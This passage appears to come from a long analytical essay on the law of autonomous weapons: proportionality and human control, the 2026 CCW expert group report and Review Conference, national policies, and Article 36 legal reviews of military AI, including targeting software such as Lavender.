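The third part of the case, and the most uncomfortable for supporters of human control, is that a machine might cause fewer unlawful deaths. A 2018 American white paper argued that automatically identifying and selecting targets can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. Jensen wants the legal standard to be the "best application possible", not the "best application humanly possible". *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) disputes the idea that machines are unacceptable because they lack human understanding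 and compassion. If an autonomous weapon could halve the number of civilians killed unlawfully, a rule requiring a human decision would sacrifice civilians the law exists to protect. Some scholars think the law might even oblige a state to use such a weapon.

Bo (2025), a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, rejects the "humans vs. AWS" (autonomous weapon systems) narrative. An armed force can usually combine the two, for instance by giving a person the machine's warning about a nearby bus, which is one reason to distrust the contrast. The ICRC argues that where a weapon that permits human intervention is available and would reduce civilian harm, the duty of precaution may require its use. The duty therefore favours whichever feasible method is likely to harm fewer civilians, and that method will vary with the weapon and the place.

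### Whether a machine can weigh proportionality

According to the argument from judgement, nobody can settle in advance how civilian harm compares with military advantage, because both depend on the situation. Destroying a tank may save a battalion if the tank is leading an assault, but may achieve very little that week if it is in a repair yard.

One version of the argument is that machines cannot do the weighing that proportionality requires. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, whom Jensen quotes, explains that to train software on labelled examples, engineers would need a set of attacks correctly marked as proportionate or disproportionate. The rule is vague by design, so such precise labels can hardly exist. The legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki replies that although the law has developed through the standard of the "reasonable military commander", it is not intrinsically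 tied to a commander's judgement, so a different standard might suit a machine.

Kurosaki has a point, because a forecast of what machines will never be able to do is a poor basis for a legal rule. But even if a system could predict exactly how many civilians a strike would kill, someone would still have to decide how many deaths destroying a tank would justify. A commander who sets a limit of two before launch has made that decision, but without knowing whether the weapon will find the tank in the assault or the one in the yard. Such a limit also resembles the purely numeric process that American targeting doctrine rejected in 2018 as the sole basis for a strike.

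A system might instead estimate the advantage itself and weigh it against the harm. Whether the law permits this is unsettled. According to SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, states seem to agree that people may use autonomous functions to "support, inform and implement" parts of these judgements. States also widely agree that this reliance has limits, but they have not agreed where they lie.

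The difficulty largely disappears where there are no civilians, as when a warship's defences shoot down missiles over an empty sea. The argument from judgement therefore applies to weapons used where civilians may be present, and especially to weapons that target people, but it does not make every autonomous weapon unlawful. The ICRC gives the example of one soldier putting down a rifle to surrender and another raising one to fire. Their movements might look alike to a sensor, but only the second soldier is a lawful target. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which autonomous weapons that target people would not carry a significant risk of violations. This does not amount to saying that existing law bans all such weapons, and the ICRC asks states to ban them by treaty.

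### Six hours over a valley

Suppose a commander learns at six in the morning that enemy tanks are moving through a valley. No civilians are there. The commander releases an autonomous munition that will search the valley until noon and attack the first tank it finds. Families sometimes flee a besieged town along a road that crosses the valley, and staff estimate a 10 percent chance that civilians will arrive in any given hour. At half past ten, the munition finds a tank with a bus stopped beside it.

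On the ICRC's account, the commander must make the proportionality judgement at six o'clock. It must cover every strike the munition might carry out anywhere in the valley until noon, and account for all reasonably foreseeable changes, so it is not enough that the valley is empty at launch. If the chance that civilians will arrive is 10 percent in each hour, independent of the others, the chance that they will arrive during the six hours is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 percent. The commander must therefore allow for the possibility that a family will be next to a tank when the munition strikes. Unless every such strike would still be proportionate, the commander must shorten the search, move it away from the road or not launch at all. A one-hour search reduces the chance of an arrival to 10 percent and lets the commander check the road again before renewing it.

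Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, doubts that anyone can finish the proportionality assessment at six o'clock. The proportionality rule applies to attacks on military targets, so someone must first verify the target, and at launch nobody has identified this particular tank. Sari concludes that the duty to verify remains open until the munition finds it. The proportionality assessment depends on verification, so it must remain open too. At half past ten, either a person with a working link must complete both or the munition must do part of the work. Sari therefore questions the ICRC's position that people may never delegate a legal assessment to a machine. Jensen already accepts such delegation in principle, provided the weapon can cancel or suspend an attack based on outside information or its own sensors.

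Sari's account describes the weapon more accurately, because a commander cannot fully assess a strike on an unknown tank. But a commander who follows it might launch after an incomplete assessment and rely on the munition to complete it. Under the ICRC's account, the commander is responsible at launch for everything foreseeable, which guards against this risk. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a strict judgement at launch can be necessary without being sufficient.

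No treaty sets a time at which the judgement expires. SIPRI (2021) left open how far ahead a commander may make it, how long it stays valid and whether anyone must update it after activation. The most sensible reading of the rules is that the judgement is valid only while the facts behind it hold. It can end when a bus arrives ten minutes later, or when the military situation changes and the tank is no longer important.

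When the facts change, the commander's duty depends on what people could have known. If nobody could have foreseen the bus or feasibly detected it, the commander has not broken the proportionality rule, even though the passengers are dead, because the rule concerns expected harm. If a scout reports the bus at 10.20 and the munition can still receive orders, the commander must call off the attack. A commander who could easily have kept a camera on the road but did not has a much weaker defence. The ICRC holds that forces must keep collecting information during an attack where feasible, and that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse them from precautions they could have taken with another weapon.

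The calculation changes again if the munition can strike several tanks. Several states, including Britain, France and Germany, measure military advantage by the attack as a whole, and the ICRC cites the Pentagon's manual alongside them. Under this approach, a vital first strike could help to justify civilian deaths in a fifth strike with almost no military value. The ICRC would allow commanders to consider strikes together only when they are related, such as strikes on several radars in one air-defence system.

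### The freedom not to shoot

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) grant their opponents' main factual claim, that autonomous weapons may follow the law at least as well as soldiers do, but still object to the weapons. The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters but never requires them to. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along a parapet, half-dressed and holding up his trousers, and did not shoot. Shooting would have been lawful, and a machine programmed to attack every lawful target would have fired.

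Earlier arguments from dignity held that a machine cannot grasp the value of the life it takes, or that justice requires human reason. Shany and Shereshevsky find these incomplete, because people program and deploy the machine. A soldier who fires at coordinates sent from headquarters may know no more about the victim than a programmer does. They stress instead that a person can still refuse at the last moment, out of pity or for no clear reason. They regard this freedom as part of the dignity of both the soldier and the target, who can hope that the outcome is not fixed. They also fear that armies will stop using force selectively and that machines will attack all lawful targets all the time.

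If engineers made a weapon spare one lawful target in ten at random, the people it targeted would have some reason to hope, and the outcome would be open, but nobody would have shown mercy. The argument must therefore rest on the value of a person's choice, not merely on uncertainty. Yet people make choices at several levels. A commander can have a weapon set to spare retreating troops, although this would not have helped the man with the trousers. An artillery crew firing from 20 kilometres away would not have seen him either. The argument is thus strongest where a machine replaces a soldier who would have seen the target.

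Heller objects that anyone who counts the soldiers who show compassion must also count those who deliberately kill civilians. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh their argument, and that the argument would be weaker if weapons could imitate human restraint. A soldier's freedom to hold fire also does not by itself oblige the state to keep a soldier there who might do so. Shany and Shereshevsky admit that it is difficult to claim that existing law prohibits autonomous weapons, and look to more general principles to give their argument a legal basis.

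### Humanity, public conscience and the right to life

The Martens clause, which appears in a 1907 Hague convention and in Additional Protocol I, invokes "the laws of humanity, and the dictates of the public conscience" for cases that the treaties do not cover. No treaty rule expressly addresses human control. A lawyer might therefore argue that the principle of humanity applies, that humanity in war includes the possibility of restraint, and that weapons must allow a person to exercise that restraint.

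Each step is open to challenge. There may be no gap to fill, since the general rules on attacks already apply to autonomous weapons. A new weapon also doesn't need permission, as the International Court of Justice found no rule making a weapon's legality depend on specific authorisation in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. Kurosaki uses the clause to support autonomous weapons, arguing that the more humane choice is whichever spares more civilians.

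An earlier attempt to derive a specific duty from broad principles met resistance. In 2009 the ICRC published guidance that used the principles of humanity and military necessity to derive a duty to use the least harmful means, even against lawful targets. Shany and Shereshevsky report that important states and commentators largely rejected it. They also warn that if lawyers may create obligations from broad principles, governments may use military necessity in the same way to justify more violence. They would prefer specific new rules. The Martens clause supports an argument for human control, but no court could confidently use it to determine how much control a particular weapon needs.

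Human rights law offers somewhat firmer support. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty on civil and political rights, wrote that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult questions about the right to life. It added that states should not develop and use them unless their use has been established to conform with that right and other international law. Shany was a member of the committee at the time, as was Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings. Heyns argued that the right to life includes a life with dignity, and that a person facing a machine cannot appeal to anyone's humanity. The committee's comments carry weight but do not bind states, and in this one the committee called for an assessment without deciding whether autonomous weapons would pass it.

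It is also uncertain how much the right to life adds in battle. Where human rights law and the law of war conflict, the more specific one generally prevails, and for attacks in war that is usually the law of war. Shany and Shereshevsky answer that there is no conflict here, because the law of war does not address whether dignity requires leaving the choice to a person, just as it barely addresses data protection, so human rights law can supply the missing rule. This is a reasonable legal argument, but few precedents support it. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that human rights law has almost never governed targeting decisions during active combat, and that its protection of life allows for competing considerations, including a machine's better record. The case for applying human rights law is stronger further from the battlefield, for example in an occupied town or a counter-terrorism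 operation, where it may be unclear whether the law of war applies at all.

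## What states have agreed to and what they refuse

Existing law leaves open how much human decision an attack requires, but states could settle this by agreeing on new rules. Since 2014 they have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties whose protocols restrict particular weapons, including landmines. A Group of Governmental Experts, open to every party, drafts the texts. Both the group and the parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text.

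### Responsibility before control

In 2019 the parties agreed on a set of guiding principles. One of them is that "human responsibility" for decisions on the use of weapons "must be retained" (quoted in Work, 2021, *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*).

A government that accepts the principle cannot blame a machine for an attack. But a defence ministry could satisfy the principle simply by putting an officer's name on the order, even if that officer had no real control over the attack. The principles are also a political commitment, not a treaty, so no court can enforce them as such.

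Four years later the parties asked the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", a mandate quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). An "instrument" can be a treaty or a political declaration, so supporters and opponents of a treaty could work on the same document for three years. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, revised this "rolling text" as the talks went on.

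### From the December draft to the September report

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December, would ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) that cannot comply with the law of war and regulate all others. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach.

A commander might want to release a munition over a valley from six in the morning until noon. Under the December draft, a person should assess the legal obligations, and those responsible should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The munition should attack only "military objects" within a defined perimeter. It should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, and it should have an off switch or a way to disable itself. The draft contained no numbers, so the commander could not have used it to determine whether six hours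 was too long.

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. In fact the meeting ran into the early hours of the next day, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), after In den Bosch had proposed to "stop the clock". The main differences are these:

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
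| Definition | "Functionally integrated" weapons and components | Weapons and components "operating together" |
| Weapons that cannot comply with the law of war | Banned from use | Restrictions remain |
| Making, acquiring or transferring such weapons | States "shall refrain" | Deleted |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", exercised directly or indirectly |
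| Ethical considerations | States should have "due regard" for them | Deleted |
| Types of target | Restricted to "military objects" | Restriction deleted |
| Legal reviews of weapons | States "should" conduct them | States "must", according to their own obligations |
| Reviews of modified weapons | States should conduct them | Left for further work |

The report is weaker only in parts. Shortly before it was adopted, Turkey's delegate listed paragraphs that used "must", including 31, 32, 34, 37, 41 and 42. In the July draft, paragraphs 31 and 32 banned unlawful weapons, including those whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. By 3 September, paragraph 34 followed wording from the CCW's preamble. Paragraph 37 deals with legal reviews, for which the December draft had used only "should". Paragraphs 41 and 42 are probably in the closing part on responsibility and accountability.

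The paragraph on manufacture and transfer had wide support but was removed because no acceptable verb could be found. In den Bosch explained the decision on 3 September, according to United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it is treaty language, and "should" would have implied that existing duties were optional. He therefore cut the whole paragraph and left the subject to possible later negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted this, and Armenia regretted that transfers were not mentioned, but none of them blocked the text.

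A smaller change may matter more to the people who use these weapons. The December draft asked states to ensure, through testing, training and instructions, that a weapon's capabilities and limits "are understood". That wording changed in September, when In den Bosch proposed instead that they *can* be understood, because understanding is hard to guarantee. A weapon with a good manual could meet the newer standard even if its operator had never read it.

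Paragraph 39 of the July draft had also required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Some delegations objected that these were not agreed terms in the law of war, and the final report omits them. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. It also complains that the report narrows the applicable law from all international law to the law of war. Presenting the report a week later, In den Bosch referred to "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is a little broader. Britain had argued during the debate that this phrase would cover all relevant legal obligations. A lawyer could therefore still argue that human rights law applies, though the report no longer states this explicitly.

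### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In den Bosch called this a working characterization, and the paragraph allows for later changes, so states still have no agreed legal definition.

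Even this description took years to negotiate. By November 2024 the group had provisionally agreed on a system that can "identify and/or select" and engage targets (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Later versions cover only systems that can identify, select and engage targets. Decision-support software such as Lavender falls outside the description because an officer approves its proposals before an attack. The talks have therefore produced no rules for much of the AI that armed forces use most.

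In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari raises several objections, the first of which is to replacing "functionally integrated" with "operating together". Under the older wording, a component was part of the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery was not part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without the data. "Operating together" is looser. In den Bosch told delegates that the new phrase meant the same as the old one and merely avoided terms that they understood differently, but Sari doubts this.

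The difficulty is greater in a network. A drone may spot a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may classify it and a third machine may fire. An hour later, different machines may perform these roles, so nobody can establish in advance which combination is the weapon. Because the description depends on what a system is *capable* of, sensors and software that might contribute to an attack could count as parts of an autonomous weapon, and states might have to submit them to legal review. Sari finds it unclear whether states intended the description to be this broad, but does not think its breadth is necessarily a flaw.

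In den Bosch intended at least part of it. In a United Nations transcript of the last afternoon, he said the group had considered proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. On this reading, a Patriot missile battery is an autonomous weapon even while its crew runs it in manual mode, because it has an automatic mode that can shoot down a crewed aircraft. A government therefore could not exempt a weapon by describing it as purely defensive or by promising to keep a person at the controls.

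He also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which may leave a gap. If officers order a weapon to attack any tank in a valley, the weapon selects which tanks to hit and falls within the description. If they have picked out a particular formation, that formation is a "specific group", and the case is apparently different. The distinction makes sense because the officers have examined those tanks, but the formation may disperse or civilians may drive into it. A future treaty would have to settle how long a group remains the one the officers chose.

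### Two words change places

The dispute over human control had narrowed by 2025. At an informal consultation that year, In den Bosch asked whether the law of war always requires direct control while a weapon selects and attacks a target, or whether people can exercise control earlier and indirectly (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). In the United Nations transcript of the 2026 debate on the relevant paragraphs, most delegations with recorded views accepted some indirect control.

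Singapore's delegate objected to a proposal that people should be able to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". This seemed to require constant control, the delegate said, which would defeat the purpose of autonomy, since a system that defends against incoming missiles may have only seconds to act. The Red Cross's representative agreed that the law does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon itself, but said it does demand control over the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

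Delegates then argued about word order. In "human judgement and control", the word "human" applies to both nouns. Israel's delegate objected that the phrase invites people to read it as continuous human control, and supported "control and human judgment" instead, as did Britain. When Portugal insisted that control must be human by nature, the British delegate replied that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs. For example, a software boundary that stops a drone from leaving an area is a control, although no person operates it.

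Britain is right about this, but the new word order makes it easier for a government to point to a weapon's settings as proof of control, much as British ministers did in 2013. The adopted text partly guards against this because it still describes control as something humans exercise. Greece accepted the change for that reason. Bangladesh worried that the phrase "directly or indirectly" would let human involvement become remote or merely procedural.

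The delegations disagreed more seriously about whether particular safeguards are compulsory. The Red Cross wanted every state to apply all the listed measures, including limits on time and area, with details varying by case. It noted that the list contained no thresholds and that armed forces already work this way. Canada did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations, which would leave a government free to apply some and omit others. Under Canada's view, the commander above the valley might be able to make up for a loose perimeter with a short time limit. That is sensible if the measures really do compensate for one another, but it is dangerous to let each government decide for itself that they do.

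### Turkey's price for consensus

A few hours before the adoption, Turkey's delegate read out a statement and asked for it to go on record. Turkey would join the consensus on the understanding that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control over a weapon. It took the word "must" to reflect only duties that a state already had. Turkey also did not accept that these passages state customary law, which would bind it even though it is not a party to Additional Protocol I.

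The report was never binding, so these reservations change less than they might seem to. France's delegate reminded colleagues that it was "not a treaty", and Panama later made the same point. A non-binding document can still influence the law if governments treat it as evidence of what they already believe the law requires. Turkey's statement guards against that use of the report. If a lawyer cites paragraph 37 against Turkey as evidence that every state must review new weapons, Turkey can point to its recorded objection.

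The statement does not cancel Turkey's existing duties, however. If the law of war already requires a commander to foresee and limit a weapon's effects, Turkey's commanders must do so whether or not the report mentions control. Turkey agreed to the report's wording but denied that it changed anything, which leaves unsettled how much human judgement existing law demands.

Turkey went further and opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. Other states drew the opposite conclusion from the same report. Austria wanted the elements to serve as the basis for negotiations. It warned that another mandate only for discussion would not resolve the remaining issues.

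### The November conference

The CCW's parties met in Geneva in November 2026 for their Seventh Review Conference, which had to decide what to do with the report. They extended the process by two years and left the legal form of the result undecided. According to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding text. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia.

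The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records states' positions at a preparatory meeting in September. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions or bans and wanted the experts' group to remain a forum for discussion. The United States praised the treatment of human judgement in the group's report but asked for more time, probably several years, to work out how existing rules apply and when states should review modified weapons. It also proposed subgroups on legal and technical questions. Neither Russia nor the United States proposed ending the talks, and India asked for more structured deliberation. The outcome in November was much closer to these requests than to Austria's.

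On the opposing side, 76 states supported a move to negotiations by September, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, about 55 percent of the treaty's 128 parties. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published halfway through the November conference, gave a higher count. That count includes states that were open to a binding text as well as firm supporters, so the difference does not show that 22 governments changed their minds in two months.

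A wider majority had formed at the UN General Assembly in 2025, when 156 states voted for resolution 80/57, which asked the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots (2025)). The resolution also reaffirmed that states must not use weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, but it recognised that new technology might protect civilians better in some circumstances. The 156 votes are therefore weaker evidence of support for a ban than they appear. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had recommended in 2023 that states conclude a binding treaty by 2026 (UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*), and they will miss that date.

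#### What the Red Cross wanted

The ICRC considered the group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but wanted a treaty to go beyond it. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two additions, one of which would ban autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted phrase closely follows the usual definition of an anti-personnel mine, which also strikes whoever sets it off.

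The ICRC feared that such weapons would endanger wounded or surrendering soldiers and that police forces would adopt them. Human rights law allows the police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a machine that fires at a type of person could hardly meet that test. Armed groups might also obtain the weapons.

The second addition would restore the limit on types of target, in a precise form. Autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. A tank remains military all day, but other objects become lawful targets through their use, purpose or location, which can change. A civilian bus that carries soldiers to the front in the morning may be a lawful target, but by the afternoon it may be carrying schoolchildren again. A target profile given to a weapon that morning would not reflect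 the change.

The rule would be simple to apply and would spare commanders some of the hardest judgements. Attacks could still endanger civilians, for example when a tank stands beside a bus. The rule would also forbid some lawful and possibly useful attacks, such as one on a civilian lorry that an enemy has turned into a rocket launcher. States with advanced weapons would therefore give up more than existing law requires, which is why the ICRC wants a treaty and several governments do not. On 18 November, during the conference, the ICRC repeated its appeal to states to preserve meaningful human control (ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026)).

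### What the consensus rule did

The need for consensus affected the content of the text as well as its final adoption. A government that liked most of a draft could wait until the last week to name the sentences it could not accept. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Supporters of stronger rules had no comparable threat, because blocking the report would have left them with nothing after three years of work. Switzerland warned on 3 September that further dilution would jeopardize the whole package. More cuts followed, but Switzerland still joined the consensus, though it regretted the loss of elements it considered important.

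The chair could deal with disagreement by deleting a passage, as with manufacture and transfer; by choosing words that each side read differently, such as "operating together"; or by adding a qualification, such as the promise not to prejudge the nature of the instrument. Each method brought the text closer to adoption but made it less useful to an officer who wants to know what the rules require.

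The rule keeps the major military powers in the talks, an advantage that Japan and South Korea both stressed. A treaty that the United States and Russia reject would not bind two of the armed forces most likely to use these weapons. If both accept even a modest text, other governments can quote it back to them. Both have now agreed that control and human judgement are necessary for compliance with the law, and critics can cite that agreement if either deploys a weapon that leaves no room for judgement.

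A majority in the General Assembly could instead open negotiations without unanimous consent. Russia considers forums other than the CCW counterproductive, and India warns against parallel sets of rules. South Africa, which wants a treaty, also prefers to stay within the CCW because it brings together states with different security interests. Supporters of a treaty must therefore choose between a weak, non-binding text that includes all states and a stronger one that would bind only those that join.

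### National formulas, applied to one munition

All the main powers claim to keep people in charge. We can compare their policies by asking what each would require of the commander with the six-hour munition.

In the United States, Directive 3000.09 (the version of 25 January 2023, now under revision) would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and a munition that stops or checks back with its operator when it reaches its intended limit of time or area. Sari (2026) notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a computer cannot be one. The commander must therefore set a limit and obey the law of war, but the directive's wording does not determine whether a six-hour limit is appropriate.

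Britain prefers "context-appropriate human involvement". It says it has no weapons that would operate without such involvement and does not intend to develop any, according to the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026). The involvement must amount to meaningful human control and extend from the weapon's design to its use. British officers would have to explain why their involvement suited the valley. As in the United States, they would have no fixed threshold for judging when they had failed.

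Germany's stated position is more demanding. It holds that people must make decisions over life and death, and that existing law requires meaningful human control. Its military guidelines reject fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate outside meaningful human oversight. But Germany, too, says the required level of control depends on the context and the weapon. A German commander might have to shorten the munition's search or keep a link to it, or might be able to argue that neither is necessary over an empty valley.

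France would ban "fully autonomous" weapons, which operate outside human control and any responsible chain of command, but not "partially autonomous" ones. Since a French commander has chosen the valley, the period and the target type, the munition probably belongs to the second group, and the state can satisfy its duty through measures taken during programming and planning. The proposed ban is clear but covers few weapons that an army would want, because commanders seldom need a weapon that operates outside their own chain of command.

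The European Union has no common army, and its civilian AI law excludes military uses, but its European Defence Fund makes meaningful human control over lethal decisions a binding condition of funding. A company that develops a munition with this money would have to design it for such control, even if the national armed force that later buys it applies a looser standard.

Russia accepts that human control is important for compliance with the law of war but wants each state to choose its "specific forms and methods". Russian commanders would then follow whatever rules their military issues, and foreign governments would have no standard for judging those rules. In a short statement in September, China supported developing rules within the CCW and a mandate acceptable to all. The statement proposed no wording on human control, so it implied no particular duty for an officer.

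The wording thus matters less than one would expect from the years of argument over it. American, British, German and French officials could all approve the six-hour search in an empty valley and reject it beside a busy road. The formulas mainly determine who has to justify the decision and at what stage. What happens in practice depends on orders, training and reviews.

### Sovereignty as a reason to refuse

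Several governments defend their freedom to choose weapons and controls by citing their own circumstances. India told the parties that states "inhabit different security realities" and opposed rules that would hinder legitimate research. Turkey insisted that nothing in the report should restrict its defence industry or oblige it to share source code or training data. According to the Lieber Institute, France values flexible guidelines that preserve its freedom of action. In den Bosch even shortened a paragraph on the duty to investigate incidents, near the end of the draft, so that it would not interfere in "internal matters".

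Part of this case is strong. A country under nightly missile attack needs automatic defences more than one with peaceful neighbours, and its government must answer to the people those defences protect. A state can also reasonably refuse to reveal how its weapons recognise targets, because an enemy could use the information to deceive them. But the December draft encouraged only a voluntary exchange of practices and allowed for national security and commercial secrets, so Turkey's caveat about source code guards against a demand the draft did not make.

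Sovereignty is a weaker reason for refusing any outside limit. A state exercises its sovereignty whether it joins a treaty or stays out, and the law of war binds it either way. An autonomous weapon often endangers citizens of another state, which has its own sovereign interest in how the attacker controls the weapon.

Russia's argument is about who may set the rules between states, so it also differs from the claim that a state must act through officials with final authority over lethal force. It is compatible with a general who examines every strike and with one who releases hundreds of weapons without looking at any target. A government can therefore defend its sovereignty against other states while giving up much of the human command over its own forces.

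India and the United States both suggested that states tell one another how they apply the rules. Each government would still choose its own controls, but others could see whether it took "appropriate" or "context-appropriate" to mean ten minutes or ten hours. Because the exchange would be voluntary, the governments with the least human control could stay silent.

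## Legal scrutiny of AI systems and of the targets they recommend

Governments have largely kept the choice of controls for themselves, so most legal scrutiny of military AI falls to each state's own lawyers and officers. They can examine a system before the armed forces use it, and each target it recommends once it is in use. Approving the system does not settle whether a particular person on its list is a lawful target.

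### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". During the drafting, some governments proposed an international body to assess new weapons, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*. The proposal won little support, so each state reviews its own weapons.

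Article 36 binds the more than 170 parties to the protocol, but few seem to comply. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 article reporting that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews. The United States and Israel are not parties but also review weapons. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Israel calls reviews the "best instrument" for keeping its weapons lawful but has not accepted a legal duty to conduct them.

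Buchan sees problems with treating Article 36 as customary law, whereas *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) says it arguably has that status. They differ less in practice, because the Geneva Conventions oblige every state to "respect and to ensure respect" for the law of war, and Buchan takes this to require a legal check before a weapon reaches the battlefield. That check could come later and be narrower than an Article 36 review, which starts when a state first studies a weapon and covers all the international law that binds that state, including human rights law.

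A standing committee, a single official or a commander with a legal adviser may carry out the review. Buchan doubts that a commander in the field will usually know enough about AI to do it well. A state may not rely on the manufacturer's opinion or on another government's review, and Britain reviews equipment even if a foreign army already uses it. Manufacturers may not have tested their systems for the buyer's intended use. According to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), an official at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said the company's main worry was that it had not validated its model for compiling target lists.

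A reviewer can also approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan imagines a robot vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes fighters from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer would turn these findings into a checklist for commanders. The checklist may be the most useful product of a review for human command, because it gives an officer a concrete reason to refuse a mission in a rainstorm. But it helps only if it reaches the officer, for example through the rules of engagement. States usually keep their reviews secret, so outsiders can't tell how rigorous they are.

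### Whether targeting software needs a review

It is not obvious that Article 36 covers software like Lavender, which proposed names but did not carry out strikes. Some software clearly forms part of a weapon. The Netherlands and Switzerland would include a targeting sensor in the review of a missile system if the sensor is a critical component. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a single weapon system because detecting a rocket and firing at it are parts of one uninterrupted process.

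People review Lavender's output before an attack, so the legal question is whether it qualifies as a "means of warfare". Lawyers commonly define this as equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. Buchan finds that Lavender meets this definition, as do Gospel, which proposes buildings as targets, and Where's Daddy?, which tracks people to their homes. Software that maps terrain or helps aircraft navigate does not meet it.

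This reading is persuasive, because an army with Lavender can attack people it would otherwise never have identified. The exclusion for maps should be applied carefully, though, because a map that labels buildings as military or civilian serves the same function as targeting software if planners choose targets from those labels. Whether the software's output helps determine whom or what the force attacks is a better test than the type of software.

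The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, not other means of warfare, so a platform such as Maven might escape review unless lawyers treat it as part of a weapon system. For parties to the protocol, the UN's broad new description of autonomous weapons could widen their duty to conduct reviews, as EJIL: Talk! points out.

Even a thorough review might have approved Lavender. Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and Gospel could in principle satisfy the formal criteria, because the main problem was how the Israeli army used them and how many targets they produced. A reviewer could make approval conditional on volume, for instance by capping the number of names per analyst per day. Article 36 provides a legal basis for this in its third category, "methods" of warfare. A method is how a force systematically uses its equipment, such as high-altitude bombing or attacks by drone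 swarms. One could argue that producing targets in bulk and checking each one briefly is also a method, and that a state must review it even if every component has already passed.

### When an update calls for a new review

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, and software changes often. Buchan would require a fresh review only after a material change. A program that defends an army's own networks would need one if it were modified to attack the enemy's, but a drone made lighter to save fuel would not. Britain's stated policy is broader and covers any change in a system's use or capability. Australia intends to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life. Assaad and Dorsey suggest that models that adapt after deployment may require continuous or repeated review.

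Buchan rejects continuous review as a legal duty, but the two positions are similar in practice, because somebody has to monitor a system to know whether a change is material. With machine learning, the size of a software change is a poor guide to its effects. Users may not notice an update that raises the rate of false alarms from 1 to 2 percent, yet it doubles the number of civilians on the list. A workable rule would be to run the same tests on every new version and reopen the legal review if the error rates get worse.

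Such tests would not detect a change of purpose. Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and its operators later adapted it for targeting through experimentation. Assaad and Dorsey call this "intention creep" and argue that it requires a fresh review. The review should therefore specify the approved use as well as the approved version. Buchan adds that a state must review a weapon again if the state's legal obligations change, for example because it joins a treaty.

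Cyber weapons raised these problems before AI did. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* proposes that reviewers of AI borrow methods used to assess cyber weapons, which also consist of software.

### What 300 trials without a failure can prove

Suppose testers show a recognition system 300 vehicles and it classifies all of them correctly. This does not prove that the system never fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, and the trials are independent, the probability of 300 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, statisticians set this probability at 5 percent:

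(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

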